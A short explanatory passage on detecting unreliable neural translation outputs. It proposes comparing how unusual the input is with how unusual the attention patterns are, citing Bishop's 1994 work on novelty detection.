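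An alarm caused by an unusual input can still be useful. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) identified inputs unlike the training data as an important potential source of errors in neural networks, and proposed measuring their novelty to judge how reliable the outputs are. Noisy text also tends to cause more hallucinations in translation. A system could therefore measure how unusual the input is separately from how unusual the attention is. If both are unusual, the input may explain the attention, and a reviewer should check whether the model can handle that kind of text. If only the attention is unusual, the alarm is stronger evidence of a problem with that output.
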